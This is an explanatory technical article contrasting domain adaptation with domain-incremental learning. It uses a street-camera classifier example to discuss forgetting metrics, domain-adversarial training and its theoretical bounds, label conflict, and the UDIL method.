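# Domain adaptation and domain-incremental learning: how they differ, and how fine-tuning a single output head goes wrong

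## What separates domain adaptation from domain-incremental learning

Domain adaptation and domain-incremental learning are machine learning problems that arise when a model has to work on data that differ from the data it first learned from. In domain adaptation, engineers adapt a model trained on one source of data to another and test it on the new one. In domain-incremental learning, they train a model on one source after another, usually without keeping the old data, and test it on all of them.

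A company trains a classifier on labelled street-camera images from city A to sort road users into cars, buses and bicycles. It then wins a contract in city B, where the streets are narrower and the buses are a different colour. If the company has left city A for good, only accuracy in B matters, and the problem is domain adaptation. If the cameras in A keep running and a contract in city C follows a year later, one model has to classify images from all three cities, and the problem is domain-incremental learning. A training run that raises accuracy in B but lowers it in A can therefore succeed as domain adaptation and fail as domain-incremental learning.

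### Domains and how they shift

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one city, one microphone or one drawing style. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) define an image domain as a distribution that has the same labels as the other domains but differs from them in appearance or content. Domain shift is a difference between the data distributions of two domains. The probability of meeting input $x$ together with label $y$, written $p(x,y)$, can be factored as $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$ or $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$, and it matters which factor changes.

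In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers only this kind of shift, gives the example of a driving system trained in clear weather that then has to work in fog or snow. In label shift, also called prior shift, the class proportions change. For example, city B may have three times as many bicycles as city A, although a bicycle looks the same in both. In concept shift, the right label for an input changes. The survey's example is a road surface whose features indicate "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet weather. With the street cameras, concept shift would arise if city A labelled minibuses as cars and city B labelled them as buses.

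Whether a model can adapt without new labels depends on the kind of shift. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, rewrite the expected loss on the target domain $T$ as an average over the source domain $S$:

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\!\left[\ell(h(x),y)\,\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. Under covariate shift, the $p(y\mid x)$ factors in the fraction cancel, leaving $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate this ratio, provided the source contains some images like those in the target. Under concept shift, the $p(y\mid x)$ factors differ and do not cancel, so labels from the target are needed to estimate $p_T(y\mid x)$.

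The same distinction determines whether a single model can be right in every domain. Under pure covariate shift, one rule from images to labels is correct everywhere, and a large enough model could in principle learn it. Concept shift produces label conflict, where the same or nearly the same input has different labels in different domains. If two cities label minibuses differently, a model that sees only a picture of a minibus, and isn't told the city, must be wrong in one of them.

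The models in question are neural networks. Most of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. The last layer, the output head, turns the features into a score for each class, and the usual softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(w_c\cdot\phi(x)+b_c\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k\right)}$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the head's weights for class $c$. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data, and the word stands here for the plain version, with no measure to protect what the network already does well. Each training step lowers the loss on new images by changing weights on which the old images also depend. When this spoils the answers on old inputs, the effect is called interference, and it needs no label conflict. A pseudo-label, finally, is a label that comes from a model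 or a clustering algorithm and that training then treats as true.

### One target, or the average over all domains

The objective of domain adaptation is a low error on the target alone:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\left[\ell(h(x),y)\right]$$

The source domain does not appear in this expression; its role is to supply labels that help achieve the goal. *PAS* (2026), a method for predicting how well a model will do on a target before adaptation, sets up the problem in the usual way, with a labelled source, an unlabelled target, and a classifier that should perform well on the target.

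For domain-incremental learning, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026), in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, maximise the average accuracy over all domains so far. Put as an error to minimise, with $h_t$ for the model after domain $t$, their objective is

$$\min_{h_t}\;\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_s}\left[h_t(x)\neq y\right]$$

Domain-incremental learning is difficult because the objective sums over $t$ domains, but at step $t$ the model can train only on data from domain $t$. Even with two domains, the objectives differ, since domain adaptation counts only city B, while domain-incremental learning counts the mean of A and B.

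| | Domain adaptation | Domain-incremental learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of domains | One source and one target | A sequence of two or more |
| Access to old data | Usually full access to the source | None, or a small store of examples |
| Labels | Source labelled, target usually unlabelled | Every domain labelled in the standard form |
| What is scored | The target | The average over all domains so far |
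| Domain identity at test time | Not an issue: every test input comes from the target | Usually withheld |

Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification. A DCASE 2026 Challenge task*, similarly describe domain adaptation as restricted to two domains, with the source data kept for comparison and only performance on the target counting afterwards. But access to old data varies in both settings. Source-free domain adaptation starts from a trained model and never uses the source data, while some domain-incremental methods keep a few old examples for replay, which means mixing stored or generated examples of earlier domains into the training on a new one. Whether performance on old domains counts is therefore a more reliable way to tell the two settings apart. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*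 makes the same distinction. It notes that the settings look alike, but adaptation aims for good performance on the new task, while continual learning (the wider field that includes domain-incremental learning) must also maintain performance on the old ones.

### How the newest score hides the loss

Suppose the company fine-tunes its camera model on city A, then B, then C, and after each step tests it on every city so far. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

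| Test city | After learning A | After learning B | After learning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| B | – | 88 | 66 |
| C | – | – | 89 |
| Average so far | 90 | 79 | 70 |

The model scores 90, then 88, then 89 on the newest domain, so its performance looks steady. But its average across all three cities at the end is (55 + 66 + 89) / 3 = 70. The first way fine-tuning misleads is that testing only in the city where cameras were just installed doesn't reveal the drop in scores on the older domains.

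Forgetting puts a number on the loss. Let $a_{s,j}$ be the accuracy on domain $j$ after the model has learned domain $s$, and let $m_j$ be the best accuracy that the model reached on domain $j$ before it started on the last domain. Kong and colleagues compute, after the last of $T$ domains,

$$F_T=\frac{(m_1-a_{T,1})+(m_2-a_{T,2})+\cdots+(m_{T-1}-a_{T,T-1})}{T-1}$$

Average forgetting is the drop from a domain's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over every domain except the newest, which is excluded because the model hasn't trained on anything since. City A lost 90 − 55 = 35 points and city B lost 88 − 66 = 22, so average forgetting is 28.5 points.

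The measure goes back to *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), which deliberately uses the best earlier accuracy as its reference point. In the paper's example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after training on that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as further tasks arrive. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the peak, but only 0.2 when measured from the end of training on the first task, because the second figure leaves out the temporary gain from the second task. Other work, such as that of Li Combeau and colleagues, measures from the end of training on each domain, so forgetting figures from different papers are not always comparable.

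An average over domains also depends on how each domain is weighted. Kong and colleagues weight all domains equally, whereas *Language as an Anchor* (2025) evaluates on the union of all test sets so far. If that means pooling the images, larger domains count for more. With 1,000 test images each from A and B and 8,000 from C, the invented model would score 83.3 percent on the pooled images, compared with 70 percent on the equal-weight average. A large new domain can therefore bring back much of the inflation that averaging was supposed to remove.

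Real figures follow the same pattern as the invented ones, though the drops are less steep. In *MILE*, Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026) fine-tuned a network to label every pixel in street scenes, using three labelled datasets in turn: Cityscapes, Berkeley DeepDrive and the Indian Driving Dataset. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, out of 100. The Cityscapes score fell from 71.79 to 63.35 after training on the second dataset and to 55.53 after the third. The Berkeley DeepDrive score fell from 60.22 to 50.22 after the third. The final score on the Indian data was 73.54, barely below the 74.10 of a network trained on those data alone, so testing only on the newest dataset would have revealed almost no problem. The final average across all three datasets was 59.76, and average forgetting, the mean drop on the first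 two, works out at 13.1 points.

Forgetting explains only part of the gap in that experiment. Three separate networks, one per dataset, averaged 68.72, while one network trained on all three datasets together averaged 64.64, although it had nothing to forget. So about four of the nearly nine points between fine-tuning and separate networks remain without forgetting. Muralidhara and colleagues suspect that the scenes differ too much between continents.

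Training in sequence can also help a network on the newer domains. In a second experiment, the same group trained a network on Cityscapes in daylight, then fine-tuned it on small datasets of fog, rain, snow and night. At the end of the sequence, the network scored 65.43 on fog, against 60.05 for one trained on fog alone, presumably because there were few fog images and the earlier training carried over. Its score on Cityscapes still fell by 8.5 points.

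### Keeping old knowledge and learning new

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks lost old material drastically after only a little training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was much worse than forgetting in people. The same networks could learn both sets of material when the examples were interleaved, so the forgetting was not due to a lack of capacity.

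An obvious remedy is to change the network less. The price is that it then learns less, and the name for this trade-off is the stability–plasticity dilemma. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the second half of it with a quantity they call intransigence, a failure to learn the new task:

$$I_k=a_k^{*}-a_{k,k}$$

Here $a_k^{*}$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on all data so far at once, and $a_{k,k}$ is the incremental model's accuracy on task $k$ just after it learns that task.

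In the street-camera example, the average score should be reported with forgetting and intransigence, because two models with the same average can fail users in different cities. Suppose the company had frozen its model after city A, and the frozen model scores 90 in A, 62 in B and 58 in C. Its average is 70, the same as the fine-tuned model's, and its forgetting is zero. If a model trained on all three cities reaches 91 in C, the frozen model's intransigence there is 33 points, while the fine-tuned model's is 2.

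The street-scene results also show the trade-off. Muralidhara and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier domains. Compared with fine-tuning, it finished about four points higher on Cityscapes and two higher on Berkeley DeepDrive, but six lower on the Indian data. The average rose only from 59.76 to 59.86. Another method used knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another, here an earlier version of the same network. It retained more of its Cityscapes performance, finishing at 64.22, but lost more on the Indian data, and averaged 60.76.

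Low forgetting is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a model that never learned a domain well has little accuracy to lose. Kong and colleagues compared nine methods on Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles. GraphKeeper forgot only 0.6 points but reached an accuracy of just 22.6 percent, while most of the others were above 85 percent.

### Why the domains normally share one head

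Domain-incremental learning is one of three standard forms of continual learning. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish the three by the role of domain identity, meaning which domain a test input comes from. They use the broader word "context" instead of "domain" and write $\mathcal{X}$ for the inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ for the contexts and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the labels within a context.

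In task-incremental learning, the system receives the context along with the input and has to learn a mapping $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$. For example, a camera model might receive the name of the city with every image. It can then have a separate head for each city, or even a separate network, and with separate networks there is no forgetting. The challenge is then to share what the cities have in common.

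In domain-incremental learning the mapping is $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$. The system receives an image without the name of the city it comes from and must classify it as a car, bus or bicycle. These classes are the same in every city, and the system does not need to identify the city.

Class-incremental learning, with the mapping $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$, adds new classes over time. The camera model might first learn cars and buses, and later bicycles and trams. It would then have to tell all four apart, including pairs such as buses and trams that never appeared together in training. The three scenarios get harder in the order given here. On Split MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits, plain sequential training ended at 84, 60 and 20 percent accuracy.

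The single head in domain-incremental learning follows from this definition. Since every domain has the same classes, one set of output units serves them all, and van de Ven and colleagues built their domain-incremental networks that way. Separate heads would require routing, which means choosing which domain-specific part of a model to use for each test input. The setting doesn't provide the domain of a test image, and a routing error can send the image to the wrong head even when the right one would have classified it correctly. Van de Ven and colleagues note that identifying the domain first is possible but not necessarily the most efficient strategy. However, a shared head rules out their simple cure for forgetting, a separate network for each context, so every new domain trains the weights that the old domains rely on.

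A shared head makes sense only if the domains have the same classes and each label means the same thing in every domain. Real datasets often have different classes. The Indian Driving Dataset has 26, including auto-rickshaw, and Muralidhara and colleagues had to map them onto the 19 classes of Cityscapes before one head could serve both datasets. If a label's meaning differs between domains, the result is label conflict, which training cannot resolve without domain identity.

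The terminology is not entirely settled. Casciotti and colleagues divide domain-incremental systems into domain-aware ones, which are given the domain identity at test time, and domain-agnostic ones, which are not. Under the definitions of van de Ven and colleagues, a domain-aware system is solving a task-incremental problem. Scores from the two kinds of system should not be ranked together, because knowing the correct domain raised the baseline's score by about eleven points in development tests for the DCASE 2026 sound challenge.

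### Where pseudo-labels come in

Standard domain-incremental learning uses true labels. Van de Ven and colleagues present their three scenarios as types of supervised learning, and Kong and colleagues and *Language as an Anchor* both provide a labelled training set for every domain. A head trained on these labels can still forget, but its training targets are as good as the human annotation. Pseudo-labels are used only in variants where new domains arrive without labels. These variants have a practical motive because, as Li Combeau and colleagues point out, a classifier may start receiving images from a new camera before anyone has labelled them, while images from the earlier cameras keep coming in.

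Work on these unlabelled sequences goes by several names, including continual unsupervised adaptation. It typically starts from a labelled source and moves to unlabelled targets, as in domain adaptation, but it also has many domains in a row and a risk of forgetting, as in domain-incremental learning. *GMM-COMET* (2026) studies a strict version, in which a trained source model, without its training data, receives batches from one target domain after another. The model receives no signal when the domain changes, may use each batch only once, and has to predict immediately. The method generates its own pseudo-labels and trains on them.

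Unlike training on true labels, training on pseudo-labels can reinforce a model's own mistakes. If the camera model mistakes a minibus in city B for a car and then trains on that label, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake, and its next pseudo-labels get worse. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation and treat it as a separate problem from forgetting. They also point out that forgetting means something different in continual test-time adaptation, the online version of the problem, in which a deployed model adapts to its own test stream. Most methods there try to preserve the source model's general ability, whereas a domain-incremental learner has to preserve its accuracy on each earlier training domain.

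The unlabelled variants also differ in what they score, and their names don't reliably indicate which score they use. *Adversarial Learning Networks* (Ambastha and Leong, 2023) describes its method as unsupervised domain-incremental learning and frames the problem as continual domain adaptation. In its experiment with Amazon reviews, labelled product categories arrive one after another, but the paper compares accuracy on a single unlabelled target category, as in domain adaptation. Continual test-time adaptation is usually scored on the current stream, which also leaves out the earlier domains.

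Li Combeau and colleagues measured what such a score can leave out. They trained image classifiers on labelled domains in sequence, let them adapt to the next domain using its unlabelled images, and then tested them on all the domains. For networks trained with plain fine-tuning and no stored examples, adaptation raised accuracy on the new domain from 30.4 to 56.4 percent, averaged over six benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by 27.5 points on the domain the network had just learned. Most of that drop came from changes to a few running averages that the network uses to rescale its features. All domains share these averages, and adaptation had replaced them with values that fitted only the newest domain.

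## One source and one target: adversarial adaptation, and its limits in a sequence

In domain adaptation, the street-camera company can use images from city B before anyone has labelled them. One well-known method, domain-adversarial training (usually abbreviated DANN), trains a network to produce features that look the same in both cities, in the hope that an output head trained on labels from A will also work in B. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the method.

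### Features that hide the domain

Their first image experiment uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, as the source domain. In the target domain, MNIST-M, each digit is laid over a random patch of a colour photograph, and the patch's colours are inverted wherever the digit has ink. People can still read the digits easily, but a network trained on MNIST does poorly on them because its training images contained only uniform strokes on uniform backgrounds.

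DANN adds a domain classifier to the usual feature extractor and output head (here called the label head). The domain classifier is a small second head that uses the same features to predict whether an image came from MNIST or MNIST-M. Each training batch holds 128 images, half from each domain. The label head learns only from the MNIST half, which has labels, while the domain classifier learns from all 128, since the origin of each image is known without annotation.

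With $L_y$ for the label loss, $L_d$ for the domain classifier's loss, $n$ source images and $n'$ target images, the combined loss is

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}L_y^{i}-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}L_d^{i}+\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j\in T}L_d^{j}\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of hiding the domain relative to classifying digits. Training adjusts the label head and the feature extractor to minimize $E$, and the domain classifier to maximize it. Because of the minus sign, the domain classifier increases $E$ by getting better at identifying the domain, while the extractor decreases $E$ by producing features on which the domain classifier fails.

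Standard training software moves all weights downhill on one loss, so it can't handle this contest directly. Ganin and colleagues solved the problem with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. On the way forward, the layer passes the features on unchanged. On the way back, it flips the sign of the gradient, which is the signal that tells each weight how to change. With step size $\mu$, the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ then change by

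$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

Suppose one feature responds to textured backgrounds. It distinguishes MNIST-M images, so the domain classifier learns to use it. The reversed gradient then weakens that feature in the extractor, unless the label head needs it to recognise digits. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0, because the domain classifier's early predictions are mostly noise, and rises to about 0.99 halfway through training. After training, the extractor and label head classify target images without the domain classifier.

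Without adaptation, the network classified 52.25 percent of the MNIST-M digits correctly. DANN raised this to 76.66 percent, and a network trained on MNIST-M with true labels reached 95.96 percent. DANN therefore closed 24.4 of the 43.7 points between no adaptation and full supervision, or 56 percent. (The paper reports 52.9 percent, which doesn't follow from its own accuracies.) These are old results from small networks. They also measure the features more than the original head, because Ganin and colleagues retrained the last layer as a linear classifier for every method before comparing them. This retraining made little difference to target accuracy.

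| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.25 | 76.66 | 95.96 |
| Synthetic numbers to house numbers (SVHN) | 86.74 | 91.09 | 92.20 |
| House numbers (SVHN) to MNIST | 54.90 | 73.85 | 99.42 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.00 | 88.65 | 99.80 |

All of these accuracies are on the target. DANN failed in the opposite direction to the third row, from MNIST to photographed house numbers, where accuracy was about 25 percent with or without it. The features of the two domains were clearly separate in a network trained on MNIST but much more mixed in one trained on the more varied house numbers, which probably explains why DANN worked in only one direction.

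The company would also have to choose $\lambda$ without labels from B. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They labeled the target images with the adapted network, trained a second network on these pseudo-labels to classify source images, and tested it on held-out labeled source images. If the pseudo-labels are poor, the second network should do badly on this test.

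### What a low source error guarantees

DANN follows from a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on the source will do well on the target. For two classes, and with $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a classifier $h$ on source and target, their answer is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)+J$$

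The first term is the source error. The second is half of a divergence, a measure of how differently the two domains can treat the available classifiers:

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_{S}\left[h(x)\neq h'(x)\right]-\Pr_{T}\left[h(x)\neq h'(x)\right]\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Suppose two of them disagree only on orange buses, and that this affects 1 percent of the images in city A but 21 percent in city B. The half-divergence is then at least 0.20. Labels from A hardly help to choose between these two classifiers, although the choice matters a great deal in B.

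The last term is the joint error, which is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains:

$$J=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\right]$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best classifier. If $h$ is wrong about a target image, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate differs from their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

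The company can estimate the source error from its labelled images, and the divergence by training a classifier on unlabelled images to tell the domains apart. Ganin and colleagues convert the error rate $e$ of such a classifier into a distance of $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. DANN reduces the source error and the divergence together. But estimating the joint error requires labels from B, which the company doesn't have, and nothing in DANN's loss keeps the joint error small.

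The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to predict the target error. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled images per domain adds a term of $4\sqrt{(2v\log 2m+\log(2/\delta))/m}$, where $v$ measures how flexible the set of classifiers is and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $v=10{,}000$, a modest value for a neural network, and 60,000 images per domain, that term is about 8, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

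Lower divergence doesn't reliably mean higher target accuracy either, as another experiment by Ganin and colleagues shows. They trained classifiers to recognise favourable Amazon reviews in one product category and tested them in another, for twelve pairs of categories. DANN reduced the measured distance between the domains, but averaged only 0.2 points more accuracy than the same network without adaptation. An older method for learning features, the marginalized stacked denoising autoencoder, increased the distance compared with the raw data, yet raised the plain network's average accuracy by 4.2 points. Combining the two methods added one more point. The older method presumably made the reviews easier to classify in both categories, which would lower the other terms of the bound.

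### When labels conflict

The joint error rises when labels conflict. Take again the minibuses that city A labels as cars and city B as buses, and suppose that they look the same in both cities and make up one image in ten. A single classifier must be wrong about them in one of the cities, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.10, and $J$ is at least 0.10 too. More generally, if $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling rules of the two domains,

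$$J\ge\int_{f_S(x)\neq f_T(x)}\min\left(p_S(x),p_T(x)\right)dx$$

so the joint error is at least the share of inputs that the domains have in common but label differently.

Aligning features can't fix this, because two identical pictures produce identical features in any extractor, and a head on those features gives both the same answer. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes from the bound that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no classifier has a low error on both domains.

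In adaptation, the model only has to work in B. A model that calls every minibus a bus is perfect there, and a few labelled images from B might be enough to find it. In domain-incremental learning, errors in both cities count, so the joint error $J$ sets a limit: a single head's average error over the two domains is at least $J/2$. In the minibus example, at least 5 percent of images will be wrong on average, however much data and computing the company has, unless the system knows which city each image comes from.

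### Perfect alignment, wrong labels

In the minibus example, the conflict is already in the data, but alignment can also create one. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with an example in which every input is a single number.

Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 otherwise. One simple rule labels both domains correctly by answering 1 for numbers between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so the joint error is zero.

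Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can do better than guess. But the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, both become 0.75. The same happens throughout the interval, where source features have label 1 in the upper half and target features have it in the lower half. Every head is wrong about each feature value in exactly one of the domains:

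$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T=1$$

A head with no source errors therefore misclassifies every target input. The joint error was 0 on the raw inputs and is 1 on the aligned features, so the bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds but no longer rules out any target error.

A different extractor would have worked perfectly. If it still added 1 to source inputs but replaced each target input $x$ by $2-x$, the domains would again fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the labels would agree. Both extractors have zero divergence and allow zero source error, but the earlier one gives a target error of 1 and this one gives 0. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs aren't enough to tell them apart. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that when the domains don't overlap and there are no further assumptions, the observed data are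 the same for a complete failure and a complete success. Alignment can also do harm when it isn't needed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem in which the standard recipe does worse than random guessing on the target, although plain training on the source would have produced a classifier that transfers.

A more ordinary problem arises when the class proportions differ. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the head must predict "bicycle" equally often in both. Suppose bicycles make up 10 percent of the images in A and 30 percent in B. Then the head's predicted shares are off by at least 20 points in total, and its two error rates add up to at least 0.20. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind,

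$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_Y-D_Z\right)^2$$

where $D_Y$ measures how much the label proportions of the two domains differ and $D_Z$ how much their features differ, provided $D_Y$ is at least as large as $D_Z$. Both use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure between 0 and 1. For the bicycles this formula gives only about 0.02, so it is much weaker than the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that it isn't tight.

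They also ran DANN on four pairs of digit datasets. Target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to overtraining the alignment when class proportions differ. That fits the theory, but alignment may not be the only cause. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar slight decline on photographs of office objects, and it became much worse when they switched off the domain classifier. In that case, alignment was limiting the damage from training too long on the source.

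Both results leave room for adversarial adaptation to work, as it did on MNIST-M. Zhao and colleagues prove a second upper bound that replaces the joint error with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. If the rules agree on the extracted features, low source error and well-matched features are enough for low target error. In MNIST-M, the digits keep their shapes and only the colours and backgrounds change, so an extractor that relies on shape can match the domains without mixing up the classes. In adaptation from MNIST to house numbers, there was much less to stop the extractor from matching one class with another.

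### What changes when more domains follow

The company now adds city C and still has to serve A and B. DANN fits this situation badly because half of each training batch must come from the source. Once the images from A are gone, a domain classifier has images from only one city and no others to compare them with.

A small store of old images is a poor substitute here, unlike in supervised continual learning, as Shen, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *Continual Domain Adversarial Adaptation via Double-Head Discriminators*. They studied one labelled source followed by one unlabelled target, with only a few source images kept. The estimate of the divergence contains a sampling error that grows as the number $m$ of source images shrinks, roughly as $\sqrt{(\log 2m)/m}$. Cutting the store from 10,000 images to 100 makes this error about seven times larger. A few labelled images can still help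 a head recognise a bus, but they give a poor estimate of how features are distributed across a whole city.

Shen and colleagues address this by training a first domain classifier while the source data are still available. It learns to judge how likely a feature is to belong to the source, using only one class because there are no target images yet. They then freeze it, and during adaptation they combine it with a second domain classifier trained on stored source images and the new target images. With the best of three training losses for the first classifier, they report 87.3 percent from MNIST to MNIST-M and 45.8 percent from MNIST to house numbers. On Office-31, a benchmark of office objects, the complete method, which includes a final stage of self-supervised fine-tuning, beat earlier continual methods by more than two points. The method still has a weakness in principle, because the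 frozen classifier was trained on source features from before adaptation, and the extractor keeps changing.

With three or more domains, aligning the newest one may also undo an earlier alignment. In an invented example, each image has two measurements, $u$ and $v$, and the network computes a single feature, $u+wv$, where $w$ is its only adjustable weight. In every city, the feature is 0.4 above the city's average for buses and 0.4 below it for cars.

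| City | Average $(u,v)$ | Average feature if $w=1$ | Average feature if $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (1, −2) | −1 | 1 |

Aligning A with B sets $w$ to 1. Both cities then have an average of 0, and a head that answers "bus" above 0 is right in both. When C arrives and training aligns it with B, $w$ becomes 0. B and C now share an average of 1, and the head, trained on the current labels, moves its threshold to 1 and classifies both cities perfectly. But the buses in A have a feature of 0.4, so the model calls all of them cars. No label has changed its meaning, and a test in the newest city would not reveal these errors.

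A real network has many more weights and may well find features that suit all three cities, but a loss computed only on B and C doesn't penalize features that fail on A. How often adversarial training produces such features is an open question. The closest measurement is the drop that Li Combeau and colleagues found on the previous domain, but most of that drop came from shared running averages, not from a domain classifier.

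### A bound over all domains

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits the error on one target. Domain-incremental learning needs a bound on the sum of the errors on all domains so far. Shi and Wang (2023) derive one in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* and use it to build a training method called Unified Domain Incremental Learning (UDIL). Every domain comes with true labels. When domain $t$ arrives, the learner has all of that domain's data, a small random sample of each earlier domain, and the previous model $H$, saved before training on $t$.

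The difficulty is to control the error of the new model $h$ on an old domain $i$ whose data are mostly gone. Shi and Wang use three estimates. The simplest is to test $h$ on the stored examples from domain $i$, but there are few of them. Another is to compare $h$ with the previous model on those examples. If $h$ is wrong, then either $H$ was wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_i(h)\le\varepsilon_i(h,H)+\varepsilon_i(H)$$

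where $\varepsilon_i(h,H)$ is their rate of disagreement on domain $i$. The remaining estimate makes the same comparison on the plentiful data of the new domain, and pays for the substitution with a divergence:

$$\varepsilon_i(h)\le\varepsilon_t(h,H)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_i,D_t)+\varepsilon_i(H)$$

Suppose the old model is wrong about 8 percent of images in A, and the new model disagrees with it on 4 percent of images in C. If the half-divergence between A and C is 0.05, the new model's error in A is at most 17 percent. If it is 0.40, the limit is 52 percent, which is of little use. So agreement with the old model on images from C protects accuracy in A only if the two cities are similar.

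UDIL takes a weighted average of the three, with weights $\gamma_i$, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ that add up to 1 for each old domain:

$$\varepsilon_i(h)\le\gamma_i\,\varepsilon_i(h)+\alpha_i\left[\varepsilon_i(h,H)+\varepsilon_i(H)\right]+\beta_i\left[\varepsilon_t(h,H)+\tfrac{1}{2}d(D_i,D_t)+\varepsilon_i(H)\right]$$

Summing over the old domains and adding the error on the new one gives the bound for all of them. Because the learner has only samples, the full theorem also contains an allowance for sampling error, proportional to

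$$\sqrt{\frac{\left(1+\sum_i\beta_i\right)^2}{N_t}+\sum_i\frac{(\alpha_i+\gamma_i)^2}{\widetilde N_i}}$$

with $N_t$ examples from the new domain and $\widetilde N_i$ stored from old domain $i$. With one old domain, 20 stored examples and 2,000 new ones, the root is 0.22 if all the weight is on the stored examples and 0.04 if all of it is on the new data. So the new data give a steadier estimate, at the price of the divergence term.

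Several established methods are special cases with fixed weights. Experience replay puts all the weight on $\gamma_i$. Learning without Forgetting, which distills knowledge from the previous model on new images, puts it all on $\beta_i$. DER++ splits the weight equally between stored labels and the previous model's outputs on stored examples. UDIL starts all three weights at one third and adjusts them during training to minimize the bound.

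It also reuses the domain classifier from DANN. The classifier learns to predict each example's domain from its features, and the extractor learns features that prevent this, with each old domain weighted by its $\beta_i$. The batches contain stored examples from all earlier domains, so the classifier compares every domain seen so far. This encourages the network to keep earlier domains aligned, though it has only a few stored examples of each.

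UDIL still faces label conflict. If it relies on stored labels, the new model has to satisfy both sets of labels and is limited by the joint error. If it relies on the previous model, $h$ has to match the new labels and also agree with $H$ on the same images, which is impossible where $H$ contradicts the new labels. The term $\varepsilon_i(H)$ adds a further limit, because training on domain $t$ can't reduce the previous model's own errors. Any accuracy lost in earlier steps therefore still raises the bound, unless UDIL relies on the stored labels instead.

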